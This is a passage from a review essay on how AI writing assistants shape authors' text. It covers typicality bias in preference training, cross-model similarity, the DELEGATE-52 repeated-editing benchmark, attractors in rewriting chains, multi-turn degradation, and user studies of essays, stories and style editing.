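The storytelling changed too. Phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common, and words such as "because" became rarer, so the narrators seemed to have already understood their experiences. This would be a serious problem for the invented novel from earlier. Its narrator is unreliable, and readers would find it harder to distrust a daughter who keeps realizing things about her mother in hindsight.

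This study has no human baseline, because the people who told the stories never revised them. Careful human editors might also have expanded some contractions and added commas. The study does show that the shared direction isn't limited to essays about self-driving cars or to small models.

Evidence on narrower requests is more limited. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compared several ways of correcting essays by English learners, including experts' corrections, a program built to make minimal corrections, and a plain request to gpt-4o-mini to correct the grammar. It notes that language models given such an open request routinely mix necessary corrections with optional fluency changes. The gpt-4o-mini model is old, but the comparison suggests that the instruction and the tool both matter, and that an author who wants only errors fixed should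 ask for everything else to be left unchanged.

For fiction, the evidence is indirect. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) studied Italian translations of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* and found systematic shifts in emotional tone, concentrated at the most emotional moments. Human post-editors' ability to restore the original tone depended heavily on the quality of the machine translation. An author repairing a model's rewrite line by line is in a similar position, although editing, unlike translation, doesn't require replacing every word. In *StoryScope*, the habits that survived line editing included very linear cause and effect, openly stated themes and too much sensory description. No study seems to have directly tested how models change fiction when editing it, by giving novelists' drafts to current models and comparing the results with the novelists'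 own revisions.

### Where the default style comes from

Companies build assistants in stages, and each stage can narrow what the finished model writes. Pretraining on a large collection of text produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good answers. Preference training, which uses human raters, follows.

Some defaults are already present after pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time or used a river, yet the model's most common metaphor for time was a river. They then added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, but the new model didn't use that comparison and produced a river 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when they repeated the example five to seven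 times. By contrast, one more example of a comparison the model already tended to use could raise that comparison's share to as much as 92%. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining but rarely introduces new ones. Their early analysis also found that a phrase's frequency in the training text doesn't alone predict which answers dominate.

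Raters then add a push of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. They looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and asked whether the more typical answer still got a higher score for helpfulness. They modeled the reward r for an answer y to a request x as:

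r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model would write it, and ε is noise. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be zero. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But α could partly measure a reasonable liking for clear prose, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear sentences may be more predictable.

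Preference training usually rewards the model for high scores and penalizes it for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model under this account is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a scene has three equally good endings, and a base model would have the daughter answer the phone 50% of the time, let it ring 30% of the time, and leave the room 20% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. A mild preference for the familiar therefore makes the novelist much more likely to see the most common ending.

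Companies often train a separate reward model to imitate the raters, and it can add errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some of these errors to accidental patterns in the rating data that the usual training process magnifies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models can give higher scores to the writing style of particular model families, probably because those families wrote much of the text in public rating data. A new model can therefore earn a higher score by sounding like an older one, even if its answer is no better.

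How much narrowing happens at each stage depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. One version learned from the answers of two other models and lost 62% of its base model's diversity during instruction tuning, averaged over 15 tasks. Another, which went on to train on answers from a wider range of sources, had lost 38% after instruction tuning and lost a further 23% in the first round of preference training. The two versions finished with similar shares of the original diversity, 38% and 34%.

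For short stories, the loss of diversity was about 63%, yet a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A company that looked only at the judge's preferences would have little reason to worry. The judge may also favor familiar stories, but base models write badly, so much of the improvement is probably real. The stories became more alike in content even as their vocabulary became more varied. Versions that skipped instruction tuning and trained only on rewards for tasks such as mathematics and coding kept nearly all their diversity in stories, but wrote no better than the base model. Reward training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's fiction, and its effect depends on what it rewards and what training came before it.

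The explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence before preference training began, so raters can't be the only cause. But raters' tastes may still enter through instruction data, much of which consists of answers by older models that had already been through preference training. The later stages can also change a great deal. Li and colleagues, for example, found that OLMo's stories lost conflict. Pretraining probably supplies the candidates, and later training determines how strongly one of them dominates. The outcome isn't automatic, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted thousands of tiny models to artificial languages and found that the amount of training data affected whether their output was narrower or more varied than the language itself.

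Abdulhai and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they didn't test. A model that has to please many raters, without knowing what any one author wants, may learn to write whatever persuades most people. That would explain why the essays in their study became both more emotional and more analytical.

### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggested that models from different companies share a default style, so an author couldn't avoid it by switching assistants. It tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long phrases in common.

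Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. *Artificial Hivemind* had compared such pairs with answers to unrelated requests, which is an easy test to pass. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the earlier paper's similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 15 models from three companies wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% involved a river. Plenty of people would also say "river", but neither team asked people for metaphors about time.

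Qiu and colleagues found that answers from different models are more alike in meaning and emotion than in wording. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale on which 1 means that two different models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more similar than randomly chosen answers. Overall meaning scored 0.905 when they compared embeddings and 0.805 when they matched individual sentences. The mix of emotions scored 0.797, overlap in wording 0.341, and the way answers opened 0.115. Character names also differ between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Elara as typical of Google's Gemma models and Elias as typical of others.

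If the same pattern holds for editing, a novelist who changes assistants halfway through her book would notice that the sentences had changed and might think she had escaped the first model's habits, even though both assistants could make the mother in her novel kinder.

Studies disagree about whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that answers to creative prompts had become increasingly similar since 2023. Qiu and colleagues also found that answers converged in overall meaning, but the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. Each model also became more repetitive, with its own answers growing closer together on 17 of 22 measures. For an author who uses one assistant for a whole book, that repetition probably matters more than whether other assistants share it.

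### Whether the model prefers anything

The word "preference" can mislead here. The raters had preferences in the ordinary sense. Training turned their choices into scores and then made high-scoring text more probable. That change in probability is enough to explain what Abdulhai and colleagues call "LLM-preferred linguistic patterns", as well as the river metaphors and the kinder mother.

A preference in a stronger sense would mean the model was trying to make the mother kind. One sign might be that it pushed harder after the author refused, or found another way to soften the mother after the author ruled out the first. None of these studies looked for those signs. The partial failure of van Nuenen's voice-preserving prompt isn't evidence of such a preference, because an instruction can make a habit less likely without eliminating it.

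"Default style" is therefore the safer term, and asking for several versions may help a writer get past the default. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they asked for one answer. The models could still produce less typical answers after preference training. The novelist's model can probably still write an ending in which nobody picks up the phone, but she may not see it if she asks for only one ending.

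## What accumulates over many rounds of editing

A novelist who works with an assistant for a year may make hundreds of requests, and the effect of a single edit doesn't show what hundreds will do together. Later edits could undo earlier ones, add to them, or move the text toward a particular form where it then stays. Her initial instructions could also lose influence over time.

### Twenty edits to one document

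Laban and colleagues built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, to measure how well a document survives repeated editing. It contains 310 work environments in 52 domains, from Python code and accounting to recipes and screenplays. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

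Long editing sessions are hard to score because nobody has a correct final version to compare with the model's. DELEGATE-52 solves this by pairing each instruction with its opposite. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The forward instruction asks the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the backward instruction asks it to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original. If an edit would destroy information, such as the order of a document's sections, the model must record that information in a separate file so that it can restore it when following the backward instruction.

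The result is a reconstruction score:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k interactions (k/2 round trips), and sim is their similarity, given below as a percentage. A program written for each domain breaks both versions into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose measures were a poor substitute. Among documents of similar length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with these scores.

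In the main experiment, 19 models each made ten round trips per document, or 20 interactions. On average they lost half the content, and the three best models lost about a quarter. The last column below shows what each model would have scored if every round trip had removed the same proportion of the remaining content as the first did.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Constant loss would leave |
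|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 14 |

A model could score well on this test by doing very little, because an edit that barely changes the document is easy to reverse. A judge model checked 12,409 individual steps and found that the models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In about one step in six, they did only part of what was asked, so the scores may be slightly too high.

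Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test, points out that it doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted, and adds that commercial systems can catch such errors with extra checks. The tested models are also no longer the newest. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so current models probably do better, but their scores don't seem to be available.

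### Why the losses slow down

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 5.8% of the content in its first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion of what remained each time, its final score would have been:

100 × 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 55

It scored 73.1, an average loss of about 3.1% per round trip. All 19 models finished with higher scores than a constant loss would predict.

Repetition is part of the reason. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. Laban and colleagues tested the effect by having four GPT models carry out the same pair of instructions ten times. GPT 5.4's score fell from 94.0 to 87.1, compared with a fall from 94.7 to 66.9 on the same documents when the tasks varied. A model apparently handles a repeated edit in much the same way each time, while each new kind of edit introduces new kinds of error. Authors usually make varied requests, so the result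 for varied tasks is more relevant to them.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. After five round trips, when most of the tasks were still new, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 79.5, already above the 74 that a constant rate of loss would have left.

Some documents are also more fragile than others. If half of them never lost anything and the other half lost 11.6% of their remaining content on each round trip, the average after one round trip would be 94.2, the same as the real score. After ten, it would be 65, compared with 55 if every document lost 5.8% each time. This is because the fragile documents lose most of their content early and then have less left to lose.

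The pattern of large errors fits this explanation. In 13.7% of its runs, Claude 4.6 Opus lost at least ten points in the first round trip. If every run had faced the same risk in each round trip, 77% would have had such a loss by the tenth, but only 49.7% did. An average curve can therefore mislead an author about her own manuscript, which may stay nearly intact through 20 edits or lose a great deal in one.

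For every model, drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Laban and colleagues conclude that the documents did not suffer "death by a thousand cuts". Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 therefore came from a few serious mistakes that nobody was there to catch, rather than from drift. An author who reads each new version would notice many of them.

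However, she would find the mistakes of strong models harder to spot. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, and she could notice a document getting shorter. For the two Claude models, deletion explained only 22% to 27%. Most of their errors left the content in place but made it wrong.

The losses also continue for as long as anyone has measured them. When the test ran to 100 interactions by repeating the same tasks, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

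### Why early scores misled

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but ended nearly 16 points apart. Mistral Large 3 started 6.4 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and ended just behind it.

Large errors help explain the first case. After one round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs had lost ten points or more at once, compared with 18.5% of Kimi's. By the third round trip, the figures were 42.1% for GPT 5 and 33.7% for Kimi. By the end, GPT 5 had lost an average of 51.0 points per run to large errors, compared with 37.3 for Kimi. The first round trip tests one task on a clean document, so it gives little information about how a model handles other tasks or a document it has already damaged. In some of the worst-scoring runs, the model could no longer follow the next instruction because the relevant content was gone.

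Early scores had some predictive value, since the three best models after one round trip were also the three best after ten. But an author who tries two good assistants on a single page could easily choose the one that does worse over a whole book.

### Fiction, length and extra files

After ten round trips, GPT 5.4 scored between 95 and 98 for fiction and between 90 and 95 for screenplays. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 90 and 95 for both, and Claude 4.6 Opus between 80 and 90 for both. These scores are well above the models' overall averages. The models scored lower on other creative formats. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 55 and 70 for music notation, and Claude 4.6 Opus scored below 55 for subtitles.

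The fiction scores are probably too high. A story can't be broken into parts as neatly as a recipe, so Laban and colleagues scored fiction with a separate method for creative writing. GPT 5 Nano scored between 70 and 80 for fiction, even though its average over all domains was 10. A model that did so badly overall is unlikely to have kept most of a story intact, so the method may be lenient, or it may partly reward text that reads well. Another analysis, of single round trips by GPT 5.2, found that documents of ordinary prose lost more than repetitive, highly structured ones. The good fiction scores therefore don't show that a novel would survive many rounds of editing intact.

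Longer documents degraded more. Laban and colleagues trimmed documents such as ledgers, calendars and playlists to different lengths and tested GPT 5.4 on them. At about 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3 after one round trip to 91.4 after ten. At 10,000 tokens, roughly a long chapter, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The documents were lists, so the figures may not apply to prose, and a complete novel is far longer than anything in the test.

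Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten. Across four models, the final gain was between 2.8 and 8.4 points. An author who attaches old drafts and research notes to every request may be making the results worse without noticing it in any one reply.

The four models that received tools for reading files, writing files and running code scored about six points lower on average than they had without them. Such tools could reduce errors by letting a model change one line and leave the rest of the file alone, but the models often rewrote files by hand anyway, and the tools gave them more text to process. The setup was basic, so this isn't evidence against well-designed editing software.

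Complicated requests were riskier too. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, scores averaged 94.0 on tasks that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6 on those that combined five. The overall correlation was weak and few tasks combined so many operations, but this gives authors some reason to ask for one thing at a time.

### Where repeated rewriting leads

DELEGATE-52 can't show whether a model shifts a text toward its default style, because it only uses edits that a second instruction can exactly undo. Laban and colleagues left out open-ended changes, such as a request for a weightier ending, because no instruction reliably reverses them. Detecting this shift requires an experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrites a text without being asked to restore the original.

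*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how texts change as they pass along a chain of language models. The method comes from research on human culture, in which one person passes a story to the next. Each model received a text, wrote a new one based on it and passed only the new text to the next model. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. The concern was that a bias too small to matter in a single output could grow along the chain. They found both biases and "attractors", states toward which the texts tended to move. The attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length.

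A small formula shows how an attractor differs from a simple accumulation of changes. Let x be some property of the text, a its value at the attractor, and k the fraction of the remaining distance that each edit covers:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(a − xₜ)

After t edits, this gives:

xₜ = a + (x₀ − a)(1 − k)ᵗ

Suppose that readers rate the warmth of the novelist's mother character from 0 to 10, that the attractor is at 7, and that each edit moves her a tenth of the remaining distance toward it. If she starts at 2, the first edit moves her to 2.5, which is easy to miss, but after 20 edits she is at 6.4. A second novelist's mother character, who starts at 9, is at 7.2 after 20 edits, so the gap between the two characters shrinks from seven points to less than one.

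Random errors would not bring the two books together, and neither would a constant push toward warmth, because it would move both mothers by the same amount. To detect an attractor, researchers therefore need to start from different texts and see whether they converge. The example also shows that authors with unusual books have the most to lose, because their plans are furthest from the model's habits.

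An attractor can also be a pair of states. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased the result. The texts tended to alternate between two forms, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. The models couldn't see that earlier version, so they weren't copying it. The cycle was especially strong for Qwen2.5-72B, in both English and Chinese, and fairly weak for Llama3-70B. Models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning, which suggests that settling into a pattern isn't always harmful.

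Cycles can mislead anyone measuring drift. Version 20 might be almost identical to version 18, which makes the text look stable, even though both are far from the original. Comparing version 20 with version 19 would show a substantial change, although the text is only alternating between two forms.

The models in both experiments are now old, and later results are mixed. In Belem and colleagues' paraphrasing chains, changes in certainty kept building up for radiology reports but not for scientific findings. The GPT models that repeated a single edit in DELEGATE-52 lost content slowly after the first few round trips. How much a text drifts seems to depend on the kind of text, the property being measured and the instruction. Experiments in which current models rewrite novelists' drafts many times would be more informative for co-writing, but there don't seem to be any.

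Rewriting chains also lack an author. An author changes her requests, which might break a cycle, and she can reject a sentence that makes a character too kind. The chains are therefore a better guide to what happens when an author accepts nearly every edit than when she intervenes often.

### What a continuous conversation adds

In the experiments so far, the model starts each edit without a record of the previous ones. In a continuous chat, it can draw on them, and its own earlier prose becomes a pattern to continue. By chapter 20 of the invented novel, the context might include a dozen passages in which the mother waits at doors and works double shifts. Another scene that shows her being kind is then a natural continuation, even for a model with no general tendency to write kind mothers. This effect persists in a new chat, because the novelist still has to paste in the draft.

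Each round of editing also puts more text between the opening brief and the current request. Some products drop or summarize the oldest messages when a conversation becomes too long for the context window. A summary could easily say that the book is about a daughter and her mother but leave out that the mother is unsympathetic. Keeping the brief in the context window doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a model can restate a constraint and still break it, as Kruthof's did.

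Early guesses also cause problems. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of generation task, giving them the instructions either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came piece by piece. The models' ability fell somewhat, but their reliability fell much more, so a model that could still do the task well often didn't. Once a model went wrong, it usually failed to recover.

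A co-writing session can go wrong on the first day. Suppose a novelist asks for an outline of her book about a daughter who comes home, but hasn't yet mentioned the ending. The model adds a reconciliation. She corrects this two turns later, but the outline has also given the mother a guilty conscience and a letter she never sent, and those details remain.

A 39% drop may be too pessimistic an estimate for this kind of work. The equivalent drops were about 13% in Singh and colleagues' short-story tasks and 6% in Zhang, Cao and colleagues' conversations with unchanging goals. The tasks, models and scoring methods all differ, so these figures don't show that the problem is shrinking, but they suggest that its size depends heavily on how the information arrives and whether the user changes her mind.

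Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is a failure between user and model to establish what the user means, rather than simply unreliable models. They report that a method for addressing this failure greatly reduced the loss across a range of models. On this account, a more capable model might not help much if it still has to guess at an incomplete request.

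*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides some support for the view that the ability is still there. The researchers trained a "student", which saw a task's information spread over several turns, to behave like a "teacher", which saw it all in one message. Both were the same model, so the student could learn only from the model's own single-message performance. After training, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached between 92% and 100% of that performance in conversation. Chen and colleagues say that even the strongest models have the same gap, but their results are for small models.

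This method would have two problems in co-writing. The teacher has the same default style as the student, so the training could help a model remember that the ending stays unresolved without making its prose less typical. The method also assumes that a complete set of instructions already exists and that the user reveals it gradually. A novelist who discovers her story by writing it has no such set on the first day, and the right answer at turn 30 may depend on something she learned at turn 20.

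Until training solves the problem, an author can imitate the single-message condition by starting a new chat and giving the model all her current commitments at once, including any changes of plan. This should remove the model's wrong guesses that survive only in the old conversation. She would still have to find and remove those that have already reached the draft, such as the unsent letter.

DELEGATE-52 leaves out all these effects. Laban and colleagues expect that a version with real back-and-forth would show larger losses, but they haven't tested this. Conversation could also reduce losses, because an author who sees an error can ask for a correction.

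### Whether drift levels off

Some results suggest that departure from the author's instructions doesn't grow forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from a goal tended to settle at a stable level over a conversation, and that reminders lowered that level. Content loss in DELEGATE-52 also slowed, although no model in the longest test stopped losing content.

A stable level isn't necessarily a good one. In the example of the mother's warmth, the changes become tiny as her warmth approaches 7, so a graph of change per edit would look reassuring. But the changes are small because most of the drift has already happened. An author would see the same flat line if the model had followed her instructions perfectly from the start.

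Partial corrections can also produce a stable level. Suppose that the novelist notices some of the added warmth and removes r points after each edit:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(a − xₜ) − r

The text stops drifting when the two changes cancel out, at x = a − r/k. With the same numbers as before, removing 0.3 points each time leaves the mother at 7 − 0.3/0.1, or 4. Although the novelist corrects every edit, her character ends up twice as warm as she intended. To keep the mother at 2, she has to remove the full half point each time. Real edits won't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how an attentive author and an AI with a consistent default style could end up with a character that neither would have produced alone.

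To find out which effect dominates, researchers would have to separate the influence of the draft from that of the conversation. They could take a novel before and after 20 accepted edits and ask for the same new scene from each version, once in a new chat with the full brief and once at the end of a long conversation. If the edited draft produces a kinder mother even in a new chat, the draft is influencing the new scene. If she becomes kinder only in the long conversation, restating the brief in a new chat should help. If she is kind in all four scenes, the model's default style is the most likely explanation, and the number of rounds matters less than it seems.

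## Experiments on what ends up in the text

Three recent experiments tested how much of a model's influence remains in a text after the author has applied their judgment. They compared text that people wrote with a model to text written without one. The texts were short, so the results cover minutes of writing rather than a whole book.

### An essay on money and happiness

Besides their work on student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States. Each earned $8 for an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to write alone and 55 to write with access to gpt-4o-mini in a chat window, which they could use however they liked. Nobody could consult the internet.

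In a small pilot, about half of the people with access to the model ignored it or used it only for information and criticism, while the others relied on it extensively. For the main trial, the researchers therefore sorted the 55 into light and heavy users by how they had used the model. The 28 light users said the model had generated less than 40% of their essay, and the chat record was consistent with this. Twelve of them had refused to let the model write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

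A judge model, gpt-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the control essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users reported a large loss of voice, roughly 1.4 standard deviations by the reported test results. They also rated their essays as less creative, by about 0.5, but reported about as much satisfaction, and about as much struggle with the writing, as the control group.

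Light users' ratings and essay embeddings resembled those of the controls. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that people who only consult a model can avoid distorting their writing. However, light users cited expert opinions, which the controls rarely did, so the model probably influenced what some of them argued even when they wrote the sentences themselves.

### Who became a heavy user

Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money, or no wish to spend half an hour on the question, has more reason to let a model write the essay. That person might also have written a noncommittal essay without the model. The researchers acknowledge that laziness or low motivation may have driven some of the heavy use.

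If the model had no effect and 40% of people would write a neutral essay with or without it, 18 of the 45 controls and 22 of the 55 people with access would do so. If 18 of those 22 happened to be heavy users, 18 of the 27 heavy users (67%) would have written neutral essays. That rate is 67% higher than the controls' 40%, which almost exactly matches the reported figure even though the model hadn't changed anyone's stance.

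The same reasoning helps check for self-selection. If the model had no effect, the 55 people with access would on average resemble the 45 without it, so high ratings among light users would have to offset the low ratings among heavy users. For voice, the light users would have had to score about 1.4 standard deviations above the controls, but the two groups scored similarly. Self-selection therefore can't explain the whole loss of voice, which is unsurprising because a model had written much of the text. The gaps in creativity and neutrality were much smaller, so an offsetting difference might go undetected in groups of this size.

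Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid the problem, because participants were assigned to the groups at random. It would measure how offering people an assistant affects their essays, which is a slightly different question. If light users were neutral exactly as often as the controls, the increase would be about 34% rather than 68.9%, because heavy users made up only half of the group offered an assistant.

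Even that comparison wouldn't show that the essays differed from what the writers meant. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not money, so there is no earlier record of the participants' opinions to compare with their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their real opinions. But "up to a point" is a sensible answer to the question, and some heavy users may have believed it.

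### Paying for originality

Participants in that trial had little reason to improve on a generated essay, because their fee didn't depend on what they wrote. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, argue that experiments with weak incentives may overstate how alike AI-assisted writing becomes. They ran two trials that varied what participants stood to gain, and registered their main analyses in advance.

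In one trial, 200 people wrote a first-person story of 250 to 350 words about a decision or dilemma. They had up to five minutes to outline it alone, then 20 minutes to write. Half of them could use GPT-5 Mini while writing and had to send it at least one request. Within each half, 50 people heard that they were entering a competition with thousands of submissions, and that the most original quarter would win $2 to $7. The other 50 heard that they were starting a writing class that graded organization and technique, and that they would earn $2.50 for an A or $1 for a B. The other trial had no outlining stage and asked 400 people for a product pitch of 100 to 125 words, again with or without a model and with a reward for either originality or quality.

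For each text, Jo and Raghavan calculated its average similarity to the others in its group:

Yᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ S(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Here Xᵢ is the text, n is the number of texts in the group, S is a measure of similarity such as the cosine between two embeddings, and the sum runs over every other text Xⱼ. A lower average means a more varied group. The table uses one of their encoders and shows how much more alike texts were with a model than without one, under the same reward. The last column gives the share of the first drafts' extra similarity that remained in the submitted texts.

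| Text and reward | Model's first full drafts | Submitted texts | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Stories, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Pitches, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |
| Pitches, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

The first drafts that the model wrote for different people were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". The submitted texts were much more varied. In three of the four groups, only a fifth to a third of the extra similarity remained, though each share is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The assisted stories weren't significantly more alike than the unaided ones on measures of shared words and phrases, but they were on most of the embedding measures. The writers had apparently changed the phrasing more thoroughly than the plot or the overall style.

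The type of reward made a clear difference only in the pitches. Among people with a model, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality, by six of the seven embedding measures. With the encoder used in the table, the originality reward offset an estimated 74% (±35 points) of the extra similarity that came with the model. For the stories, the estimate was 30% (±85 points), so it is unclear whether the reward helped.

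An earlier version of the paper reported a significant effect for the stories. Its test treated the stories' scores as independent, but each score depends on the other stories in the group. The revised calculation accounts for this dependence and gives a larger margin of error.

The researchers also saved each text every five seconds of activity. Stories written with the model grew more varied from about minute 5, and the two reward groups began to separate around minute 12, when many people were moving from requesting drafts to editing. This analysis was exploratory, and the final difference between the two groups wasn't significant, so the separation could be due to chance.

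Some of the earlier increase may also come from changes in the sample. The analysis included a story only once it reached 200 words, and someone who pasted in a draft could reach that length within minutes. Stories that people wrote themselves would have entered later and made the sample more varied, even if nobody had edited anything.

The averages also combine very different ways of working. Of the 100 people who wrote stories with a model, 91 asked for at least one full draft. Counting only ten-word sequences that the model produced first, 37 people took less than a fifth of their story from the model and 27 took more than four fifths. Some of those who took little said they disliked the draft and decided to write the story themselves. A group's stories can therefore become more varied because some people discard the model's text while others submit it nearly unchanged.

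Among the story writers rewarded for originality, those who took less text from the model wrote stories about as varied as those of people writing alone, while those who took more wrote stories that were more alike. But the participants chose how much to take, so this comparison has the same weakness as the essay trial's comparison of heavy users with controls.

### Variety across authors and fidelity to one

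Jo and Raghavan provide good evidence that authors can undo much of a model's tendency to make texts alike. They don't show that each text came closer to what its author wanted, because a group's diversity score would stay the same if someone shuffled its 50 stories among the authors.

Low diversity isn't proof of drift either. A hundred people who believe that money helps up to a point would write similar essays, and every essay could express what its author meant. A reward for originality might even draw a writer away from her first plan. The novelist from the earlier examples might replace her quiet ending with a stranger one to win the story competition. That would be development of intent, but we couldn't tell from the gain in diversity whether the model had left the rest of her plan intact.

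Participants in the story trial outlined their character, setting, conflict, resolution and plot before the model became available. Jo and Raghavan used these outlines to check whether the groups were equally varied at the start, but they could also be used to measure fidelity. Comparing each finished story with its outline would show how often the resolution changed, and whether it changed more often with a model. Part of any difference could still come from new ideas that authors knowingly took from the model.

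### Editing a draft until it sounds right

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, compared each text with its author's own writing, though for style rather than meaning. From a list of eight kinds of text, participants chose six in which their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They wrote two of the six alone. For each of the other four, they listed some invented details, which the model o4-mini turned into a draft of about 150 words. Participants then spent at least two minutes editing the draft to sound like themselves.

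The researchers randomly chose which texts each participant wrote alone, so this study avoids the self-selection in the essay trial. Some selection remains, because they excluded anyone who didn't finish or who never edited a draft. That left 81 of the 100 people recruited, so the results describe people who made some effort.

The main measure of style was LUAR, an encoder that gives similar embeddings to texts by the same author. In a test on the participants' unaided texts, it picked the right author from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. For the texts where participants considered style most important, editing raised similarity to their own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. This shrank the gap between the two scores by roughly 40%, but the edited drafts were still clearly closer to model-written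 text.

Editing moved a draft further toward its editor's own style than toward other participants' styles, so it didn't just make the text sound more human in general. But an edited draft was more like other people's edited drafts than like anything its editor had written alone.

The participants, however, felt that their edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided texts did, with ratings differing by only 0.01 standard deviations. For similar writing in future, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone, and three to use the draft as it was.

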